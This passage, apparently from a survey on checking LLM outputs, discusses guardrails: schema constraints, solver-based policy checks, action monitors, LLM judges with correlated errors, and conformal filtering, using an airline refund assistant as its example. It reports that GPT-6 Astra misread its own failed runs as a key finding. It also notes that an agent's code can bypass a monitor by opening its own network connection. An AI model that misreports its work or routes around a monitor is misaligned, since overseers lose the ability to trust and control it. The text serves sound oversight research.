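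In their demonstration, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small early model, what year Noam Chomsky was born, and it produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. When they allowed only a four-digit year starting with 19, it gave 1952, which fit the format but was wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, scored form and content separately for five small open models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of a model's outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints all of them did. Constraints also improved some of the content. Two models had been writing the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and gave the correct numbers when forced to write numbers. Another task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model requested only the search. Constraints did not correct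 this because the schema accepted a single request. Another model requested both, but the body of its email was only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Fourteen handmade tasks are too few to estimate rates reliably, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same gap on a public benchmark of tool calls (requests for other software to act). The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote well-formed calls every time, and constraining their output did not change the share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

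Small models may lose accuracy when their output must follow a rigid schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and the schema can leave no room for them. OpenAI suggests adding a reasoning field before the answer field.

### Recomputing totals, dates and ranges

Once the output is complete, ordinary code can check things that a grammar handles badly or not at all, such as whether a column of numbers adds up. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a Python library that validates the finished record against the developer's definition, even after constrained decoding has shaped it.

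Suppose a customer cancels a ticket in time for a refund. The assistant's draft lists a fare of $240 and taxes of $35, deducts a fee of $50 and promises a refund of $235. Code that recalculates the refund gets $225 and blocks the draft. It can also check that a date exists, that a refund is no larger than the ticket price, and that "five days before departure" agrees with the two dates in the message.

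The errors that code can catch depend on where it gets its numbers. If the draft misstates the fare as $340 but adds correctly from there, code that checks only the addition will pass it. Code that takes the fare from the booking system would catch the error.

A range check that accepts any deadline from 0 to 365 days won't catch the 90-day answer. To reject that answer, the code needs the rule that a customer must ask before departure, and someone has to write that rule in a form a computer can apply.

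### Translating a policy into logic

A programmer can write a few such rules by hand. For long policies with many exceptions, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a guardrail that uses language models to translate the policy into logic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the customer uploads a document and the service extracts variables and rules from it, which people can inspect, test and correct before use. For the airline's refunds, the variables might be *askedBeforeDeparture* and *refundDue*, each true or false, with the rule that *refundDue* is true exactly when *askedBeforeDeparture* is true.

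When the assistant drafts an answer, language models translate it into a premise P and a conclusion C in terms of those variables. "You flew last week, but you can still claim a refund" becomes

P: not *askedBeforeDeparture*

C: *refundDue*

An SMT solver then takes over. This is a program that searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical formulas true together, or proves that no such values exist. With M for the policy's rules, the main verdicts are:

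- Valid, if M and P together imply C.
- Invalid, if M and P together imply that C is false. The refund answer above gets this verdict.
- Satisfiable, if C could be true or false given M and P.
- Impossible, if P already contradicts M.

If the translation is correct, a promise of 60 days or "three months from your flight home" produces the same premise and conclusion as the 90-day answer, so the solver rejects all three.

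The solver is most useful when conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presented the research behind the service, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) works through an example about a park's admission fees. A senior asks whether $35.40 will cover admission in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Admission costs $35.75 with the 40% senior discount, the processing fee and the tax, but the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Although using credits caps the discount at 25%, $15 of credit brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had approved the chatbot's answer with plausible reasoning.

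To guard against mistranslation, the service has three language models translate each answer separately, and the solver tests whether the translations agree in meaning. By default all three must agree. If they don't, the service labels the translation ambiguous. This takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a chat.

### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The figure above 99% in the research is for something else, which An and colleagues call soundness:

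soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The checks were tested on 563 answers to questions about written policies, with each answer judged three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. Ten of these were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But two thirds of the decisions concerned correct answers, which can't be wrongly approved, so a guardrail that approved everything would still score 67%. Among the 558 decisions about faulty answers, the ten wrong approvals come to 1.8%. The checks also approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions. The soundness score doesn't reflect this, since a guardrail that approved nothing would score 100%.

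| Checker | Soundness | Faulty answers approved | Correct answers approved | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| AWS checks, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

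An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that in a bank or a hospital a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless referral to a person. That seems fair, and for such a user the ordinary accuracy of 42% isn't the right measure. Still, requiring three language models to agree worked almost as well as the AWS checks with a single translation. Much of the high soundness on this test therefore seems to come from approving less often rather than from the logic.

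The test also used rules that nobody had corrected after the automatic translation. In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours fixing the rules. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero out of 18. This is encouraging, but zero wrong approvals in 18 faulty answers rules out only miss rates above about 15%, and only about a third of the 62 tests were new to the people who fixed the rules. In the larger test, the researchers had made most of the faulty answers by mechanical edits, such as deleting a condition or negating a claim. They caution that real models may make other kinds of errors, which a guardrail against unfamiliar errors would need to catch.

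When the checks do not approve an answer, the service returns its findings to the application, which determines what happens next. The application can send the findings back to the model for a revision. On the policies of six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

An answer can pass all the checks described so far and still be false. Suppose on 10 May the assistant writes, "Your flight leaves on 14 May, so you can still ask for a refund." The record is well-formed, the dates are in order, and the conclusion follows from the policy. But the customer's flight left on 4 May. The solver tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and it took the departure date from the draft. Only a check against the booking system would catch the error.

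### Monitors on actions

If the assistant can pay refunds as well as describe them, the guardrail can also check each request before the payment is made. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, argue that software should treat a model's tool call as a proposal and compare it with the rules and the true state of the system before running it. In one of their examples, a model misunderstands the situation and issues a correctly written command that shuts down a critical database.

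For a refund, the airline's monitor could require that the booking record shows a request before departure, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money goes to the card used for the booking. The monitor would then block a payment to any other account, whatever errors led the model to request it.

In a benchmark of their own, He and Yu tested a prototype that guards cloud servers. Its rules stopped 93% of the unsafe requests, and a second check, on whether each request fitted the reason the model gave for it, stopped the other 7%. The typical delay was 12 milliseconds. They also describe two related systems. AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. An airline's rule might run on every refund, check whether the amount is over $500 and, if it is, ask an employee. Pro2Guard can intervene earlier because it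 estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state from its current one.

The idea of restricting an untrusted system's outputs is older than language models. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover. Shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, uses a model of the environment to identify actions that could make breaking a safety rule unavoidable, and blocks or replaces them.

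Both designs have to look ahead, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air when the next command is bad. The airline's assistant is easier to guard, because if the monitor wrongly holds back a refund, the airline can pay it the next day.

### When a perfect guard exists

A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids a given output. Amer and colleagues proved that, for a model that can emit every finite string of text, a perfect guard (one with no misses and no false alarms) exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

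If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard yields an algorithm that decides the policy. The guard checks an output together with its prompt, so to determine whether a text w is forbidden, the algorithm first has to find a prompt that can produce w. It tries every combination of prompt and random draw in a fixed order until the model outputs w. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then runs the guard on that prompt and w and returns the guard's verdict.

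By the same reasoning, any guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it misjudged only finitely many outputs, a programmer could list them as exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. Randomness doesn't help, because any guard that makes random choices, including one built on a sampled language model, misjudges some particular output at least half the time.

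Three policies show the contrast:

- **Banned phrases.** This policy is decidable. A finite automaton, the same kind of machine that drives constrained decoding, reads the text once and has the verdict at the end.
- **False statements of arithmetic.** This policy is undecidable once statements can combine addition, multiplication and phrases like "for every number". It follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which no machine can list all the true statements. With addition alone, truth is decidable, and a single sum such as a refund total is easy.
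- **Programs that do something forbidden.** This is undecidable too. Take any program A and write a program B that first runs A, with no outside effect, and then pays a refund to the wrong account. B makes the payment only if A eventually finishes. A guard that judged every such B correctly would settle whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

A monitor on actions avoids the last problem because it doesn't have to predict anything. It lets B run and blocks the payment if B requests it. If A never finishes, B never requests the payment and the monitor never interferes. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes, as long as the forbidden actions form a definite set and the monitor can see and stop every action.

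The advantage disappears when the rule forbids certain text. A monitor can observe that an email is being sent, but to stop only the emails that contain a falsehood, it has to judge their content, as a guard does. A monitor that can only stop actions can enforce "never pay the wrong account", but not "file every request that you promise to file", because it can't make an action happen.

### What the theorem leaves open

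Amer and colleagues also show why the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate in use. For any small probability, say one in a million, some finite collection of texts accounts for all of the model's output except a share smaller than that. A guard that passes the permitted texts in the collection and blocks everything else never misses an error, and its chance of a false alarm on any output is below one in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, including arithmetic truth. However, building it requires knowing which texts in the collection are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single method can determine this for every collection.

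Real systems also stop at some maximum length, so they can't emit every text, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. With a finite number of possible outputs, a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as a table with a verdict for each one. Nobody could build that table, because GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and outputs of exactly 100 tokens would alone need about 10^470 entries. But a short program might give the same verdicts for a particular policy, and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

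The theorem limits what a supplier can promise in general more than how well a guardrail can work. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who bans outputs by their meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate and the kind of use it applies to. But a supplier can reasonably promise to enforce a format, a phrase list or a rule about payments perfectly.

### Where formal checks fail in practice

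The weakest step is usually the translation from ordinary language into logic. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning with a solver. The system can prove that the translated reasoning follows from the translated premises, but it can't guarantee that either matches the original text or that the premises are true. According to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), developers routinely check that a formula is well-formed, but checking that it keeps the meaning of the text remains an open problem. One method translates the formula back into words and then into logic again, and uses a solver to compare the two formulas, but it would miss a misreading that appears in both.

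In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy into a precise specification, then writes checking code and a proof, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the code matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors that would make the code depart from the specification, but whether the specification matches the written policy still depends on the language model. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) similarly notes that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

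Sometimes the original text is ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may get a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway. A solver can't settle this, so someone at the airline has to decide.

Rules can also be incomplete, which can cause both false alarms and misses. Early in its policy, Ryanair rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and it lists the exceptions much later. The automatic translation turned the early sentence into a rule without exceptions, so the checks raised a false alarm, returning "impossible" when an answer correctly promised a refund to a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding. As an example of a miss, AWS describes a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether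 a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid".

An answer can satisfy a complete set of rules and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a statement than logically follows. Suppose the airline does refund business-class tickets after travel, and the assistant tells a customer with an economy ticket that "some tickets are refundable after travel". The statement is true, and a solver would approve it, but the customer will probably think it applies to her ticket. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model look for such inferences after the solver has finished, since language models tend to make the same ones people do.

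Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) note in *guardscope* that a monitor can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed, and that an agent's code may bypass that point, for instance by opening its own network connection. If the airline's monitor checks the refund tool, but the assistant can also run scripts that write directly to the payments database, a wrong refund can go out without the monitor checking it.

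## Using a second model as the checker

Nobody can write a formal rule for every answer an airline's assistant might give. A language model used as a checker, which researchers call a judge, can assess any draft without a schema or a solver. It can flag an error nobody has seen before, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake as the model that wrote the draft.

### How a judge produces a score

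The judge's prompt contains at least the customer's question, the assistant's draft and an instruction such as "Reply yes if this answer is correct and no if it isn't." The developer can also add the policy page, a reference answer or a list of points to check.

The guardrail needs a number to compare with its threshold. If the supplier reveals token probabilities, the probability of "no" can serve as the score. Otherwise, the guardrail can ask the judge several times and use the share of "no" verdicts, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. A judge can also give a mark out of ten or pick the better of two drafts. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which judges favored long answers and options in certain positions. A guardrail that compares two drafts should therefore try both orders.

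A judge that has the policy page does the same job as an entailment classifier. It still passes some unsupported claims, as GPT-6 Astra did in Do Rosario and Atef's comparison. Without a document, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

### When checking is easier than answering

Suppose a customer wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo for under $300, with at least an hour at each connection. Finding such a route can mean searching thousands of combinations, but checking a proposed one only requires adding up the fares and comparing the connections with the timetable. A judge much weaker than the assistant could do that well.

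Now suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 21 days to report lost baggage. Without the policy page, the judge can check this only by recalling the deadline, as the assistant had to. A reader's comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that in such cases the judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. It then passes any error that it would have made too.

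In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated judges of this kind using recorded answers to multiple-choice questions, counting a model's answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. On recall questions, a small, cheap judge will therefore raise many false alarms about a stronger assistant.

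### What a second judge adds

Suppose the airline uses two judges that each miss 10% of wrong drafts, and it blocks a draft if either judge flags it. If the judges are independent, a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss too, and together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, with m for the miss rate of each judge and ρ for the correlation between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

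A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 wrong drafts a day, of which a single judge would miss 100.

| Correlation between misses | Wrong drafts that both judges miss | Share of one judge's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9% |

Misses can be correlated even if the judges have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose each judge misses 5% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones, and one error in ten is hard. Each judge then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both judges miss the same error 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%, of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

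### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter compares the results, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli show why this was attractive. Say each of three versions fails with probability p, one in a million, and the system fails only when at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, the system's failure rate is 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a trillion. A program that runs once a second would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing each hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

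Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that program versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, so two typical versions would fail together on about one input in two million if their failures were independent. They failed together far more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some researchers disputed the credibility of such experiments, but others reached the same conclusion in their own.

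Butler and Finelli accept the assumption that hardware breakdowns are independent. Computers in separate cases with separate power supplies share few physical causes of failure. But programming errors come from faulty human reasoning, and separate teams can make the same mistakes.

They also argue that at very low failure rates an experiment can disprove independence but can't establish it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence predicts that two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually do so once in 10 million hours, the shared failure rate is 1,000 times the prediction, yet a century of testing would most likely show no shared failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

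Language-model judges are easier to test because they fail much more often. Say two judges each miss 10% of 1,000 drafts that people have confirmed are wrong. Both should miss about 10 of the same drafts if their misses are independent, and about 55 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The airline could easily tell these cases apart. But to show that the pair misses fewer than one error in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 confirmed errors with no joint misses. Even then, the result would apply only to errors like those in the sample.

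### The same model and its relatives

The model that wrote the draft is the most convenient judge but the least useful one, because it has the same knowledge gaps, repeats many of its own errors and tends to be overconfident in its own answers.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried leading models on its staff's regular work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is a single case, and nobody had asked Astra to act as a judge, but a model that misreads its own results in this way would probably approve a draft that repeated the mistake.

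Using a different model from the same family as the checker is only a partial remedy. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama 3.1 70B, marking 71% of the Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's. But when the same questions came with answer options so that software could grade them, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

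The bias goes beyond families. To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, the same as for two judges with a correlation of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

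Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy could explain part of this, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They caution that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

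### Judges from other developers

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

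The developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models will make different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Accuracy can matter more than a shared developer in how often two models agree on errors. In the researchers' statistical model of the Helm data, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture added another 8. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and also found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose. Errors were only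 slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

This complicates the choice for the airline, which would naturally pick two of the most accurate models it can afford. That may still be the right choice, because Kim and colleagues' percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, and highly accurate models have fewer such questions. Two strong judges may therefore miss fewer errors in total than two weak ones, even though they agree on a larger share of their mistakes.

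Faulty answer keys may also inflate the figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that Goel and colleagues also used. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. For six of those seven, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one right answer. But most of the 160 questions had a single, correctly labelled answer, so faulty keys can't explain all of the shared failures.

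### Choosing judges that fail on different errors

Instead of relying on developers' names, a company can compare how models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the models' texts shared. With C(x) for the compressed size of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance is

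(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 700 bytes, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. If it takes 850 bytes, the texts share less structure and the distance is 0.9.

The program can also rate texts as similar just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distance explained by the shuffled distances. This step is essential because without it, a larger distance went with slightly more shared failure.

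They compared the corrected distances with the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. After a correction for chance, the average score was 0.167 for the pairs closest in structure and 0.086 for the pairs furthest apart. Shared failure barely varied with differences in the meaning of the responses, a more obvious thing to compare, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139.

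So a company without access to models' internal workings can still look for models that are less likely to fail together. But the link is modest, and even the pairs furthest apart shared more errors than would be expected by chance. Tieman and Markou also didn't test whether a system built from such pairs catches more errors.

Giving each judge different evidence should help more, since it removes a cause of shared misses. If one judge has the policy page and the other has the customer's booking record, the second can reject the assistant's false claim to have filed a request. This works even if that judge is a copy of the assistant, because the record contains information the model couldn't otherwise know. If both judges have the same outdated policy page, they may both approve the same wrong deadline, even if they come from different developers.

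The judges can also have different tasks. One might answer the customer's question without seeing the draft, so that the draft can't influence its answer. Another might list every action reported in the draft and look for a record of each.

The case for separate evidence and separate tasks rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Kim, Goel, Tieman and their colleagues compared models on the same questions with the same information, so their results don't show how much either remedy would reduce joint misses. Manakul and colleagues got better results with Wikipedia than with extra samples, which supports using outside evidence but doesn't show that two judges with different evidence miss different errors.

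The airline can measure this by running several pairs of judges on the same 1,000 confirmed errors. Suppose two expensive judges with the same task each miss 100 errors, and 55 of those are errors they both miss. Two cheap judges with different tasks each miss 150, but only 30 are errors they both miss. If the two pairs raise about as many false alarms, the cheap pair is the better choice, even though each expensive judge catches more errors on its own than either cheap one.

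## Turning a score into a decision with a known error rate

Whichever detector the airline uses, it still has to decide how high a draft's score must be before it stops the draft. That depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does, which the score doesn't measure.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The detector flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 160 wrong outputs and 490 correct ones, so only about 25% of its 650 flags are right. The guardrail passes the other 9,350 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate among the answers customers see falls from 2% to about 0.43%.

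Most of the flags are wrong because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. With π for the model's error rate, s for the share of errors the detector catches and f for the share of correct outputs it flags,

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the model.

| Model's error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | False alarms | Flags that are right | Error rate among passed outputs |
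|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 5% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 0.43% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 0.02% | 1.6 | 500 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the number of flags falls only from 650 to 515. If an employee needs three minutes to check each flag, the time per error caught rises from 12 minutes to more than an hour and a half. An employee who finds nothing wrong with 31 out of 32 flagged outputs may also stop reading them carefully. For a quarter of the flags to still be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% of correct outputs to about 0.5%.

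The table probably overstates the detector's performance, because it assumes that the detector still catches 80% of errors as the model improves. The errors that remain may be harder to catch, as Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors suggest.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Researchers call this kind of filtering selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to classify. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those it answers. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among passed outputs. In the first example, coverage is 93.5% and selective risk is 0.43%.

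A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate among those answers). Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. The airline can use this curve to find how many answers it would have to withhold to reach a given error rate.

A drop in the number of errors doesn't prove that a detector is good. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the fabrication rate if fabrications are counted per question asked. If the airline withheld a random 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs, customers would see about 180 wrong answers instead of 200, but 2% of the answers they saw would still be wrong. Comparing two detectors fairly therefore requires setting their thresholds so that both pass the same share of outputs.

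The gap between detectors can depend heavily on where on the curve they are compared. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. It compared two signals for choosing which answers to give: average token probability and the model's own check of its answers. When the system answered 80% of the questions, 36.9% of its answers were wrong with average token probability and 27.1% with self-checking. With a tolerated error rate of 10%, the system could answer 0.9% of the questions using average token probability and 46.3% using self-checking. Self-checking helped less on another benchmark, TruthfulQA, where total token probability did better than either signal.

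### Setting the threshold from costs

To choose a point on the curve, the airline needs to know what an error costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and an abstention earns nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the system should always answer. Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

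They stress that the cost of an error depends on the subject, since a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Suppose a right answer saves the airline $5 of an employee's time and a wrong refund promise costs it $195. Then L is 39, and the assistant should answer only if it has more than a 97.5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer about the airport lounge costs only $5, any chance above 50% is enough. So one threshold for all questions will be too loose for refunds, too strict for the lounge, or both.

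The formula uses the real probability of being right, which a model's stated confidence may not match. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, but their negative scores at the higher penalties show that they were overconfident. A model with accurate confidence estimates could have avoided negative scores by abstaining whenever it expected an answer to lose points on average.

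The airline can grade a sample of drafts, called the calibration set, and measure how often those with a given detector score are right. It then doesn't have to rely on stated confidence. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes tuning a threshold on such data without claiming a formal guarantee for it.

A threshold's measured error rate can be low by luck. If a threshold passes 1,000 calibration drafts and 10 are wrong, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be 1.7%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the airline could accept at most 4 errors among 1,000 passed drafts. It would have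 to block more drafts than if it relied on the measured rate alone, and more still if the calibration set were smaller.

### Conformal prediction from the start

Conformal prediction is another way to set a threshold from a calibration set. It works with any model and any score, and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

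It does need exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the next case from real use is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging stream of questions meet this condition, but calibration questions from January and a new question asked during a strike in December probably don't.

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability to each of five fare types a customer might have bought. The airline takes 99 past cases where it knows the fare type. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave to the correct type, so a higher score means a worse prediction. Then it sorts the scores.

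The next case also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. By exchangeability, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking of all 100 cases. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. With n calibration scores and a tolerated error rate α, the general rule is to take the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

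where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the software keeps every fare type that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The right type will be among them at least 90% of the time. If only one type is left, the assistant can go ahead, and if two are left, it can ask the customer.

A strict error target requires a large calibration set. With 99 scores and a tolerated error rate α of 0.5%, the threshold would be the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the software has to keep every option. The set needs at least 1/α − 1 scores, or about a million for an error rate of one in a million.

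The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the airline might have drawn. The success rate in use varies with the particular set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 scores and about 1 point for sets of 999.

### Removing claims until the rest are correct

A list of possible answers makes sense for fare types, but ten versions of a long reply would be impractical. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied the method to free text by deleting doubtful claims, which they call conformal factuality. They used GPT-4 to split an answer into claims, then scored each claim by how many of five further sampled answers repeated it. Here, a higher score suggests that the claim is more likely to be correct.

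To calibrate the method, people label every claim in a set of answers as true or false. Suppose one of the airline's calibration drafts contains these claims:

| Claim | Samples that repeat it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The airline pays refunds to the original card | 5 | Yes |
| Customers must ask before departure | 4 | Yes |
| Refunds arrive within three days | 2 | No |
| The cancellation fee is $20 | 1 | No |

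No claim that scores above 2 is false, so 2 is this draft's safe threshold. The airline finds the safe threshold of each of its 99 calibration drafts and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 3. From then on, the guardrail deletes every claim that scores 3 or less, and GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a reply.

The proof is the same as for fare types. There is at least a 90% chance that the next draft's own safe threshold is no higher than the 90th smallest, in which case every claim left in the reply is true. This assumes that joining the claims doesn't change them or add new ones.

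Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three sets and checked GPT-4's claims themselves. Fewer than a third of the short biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

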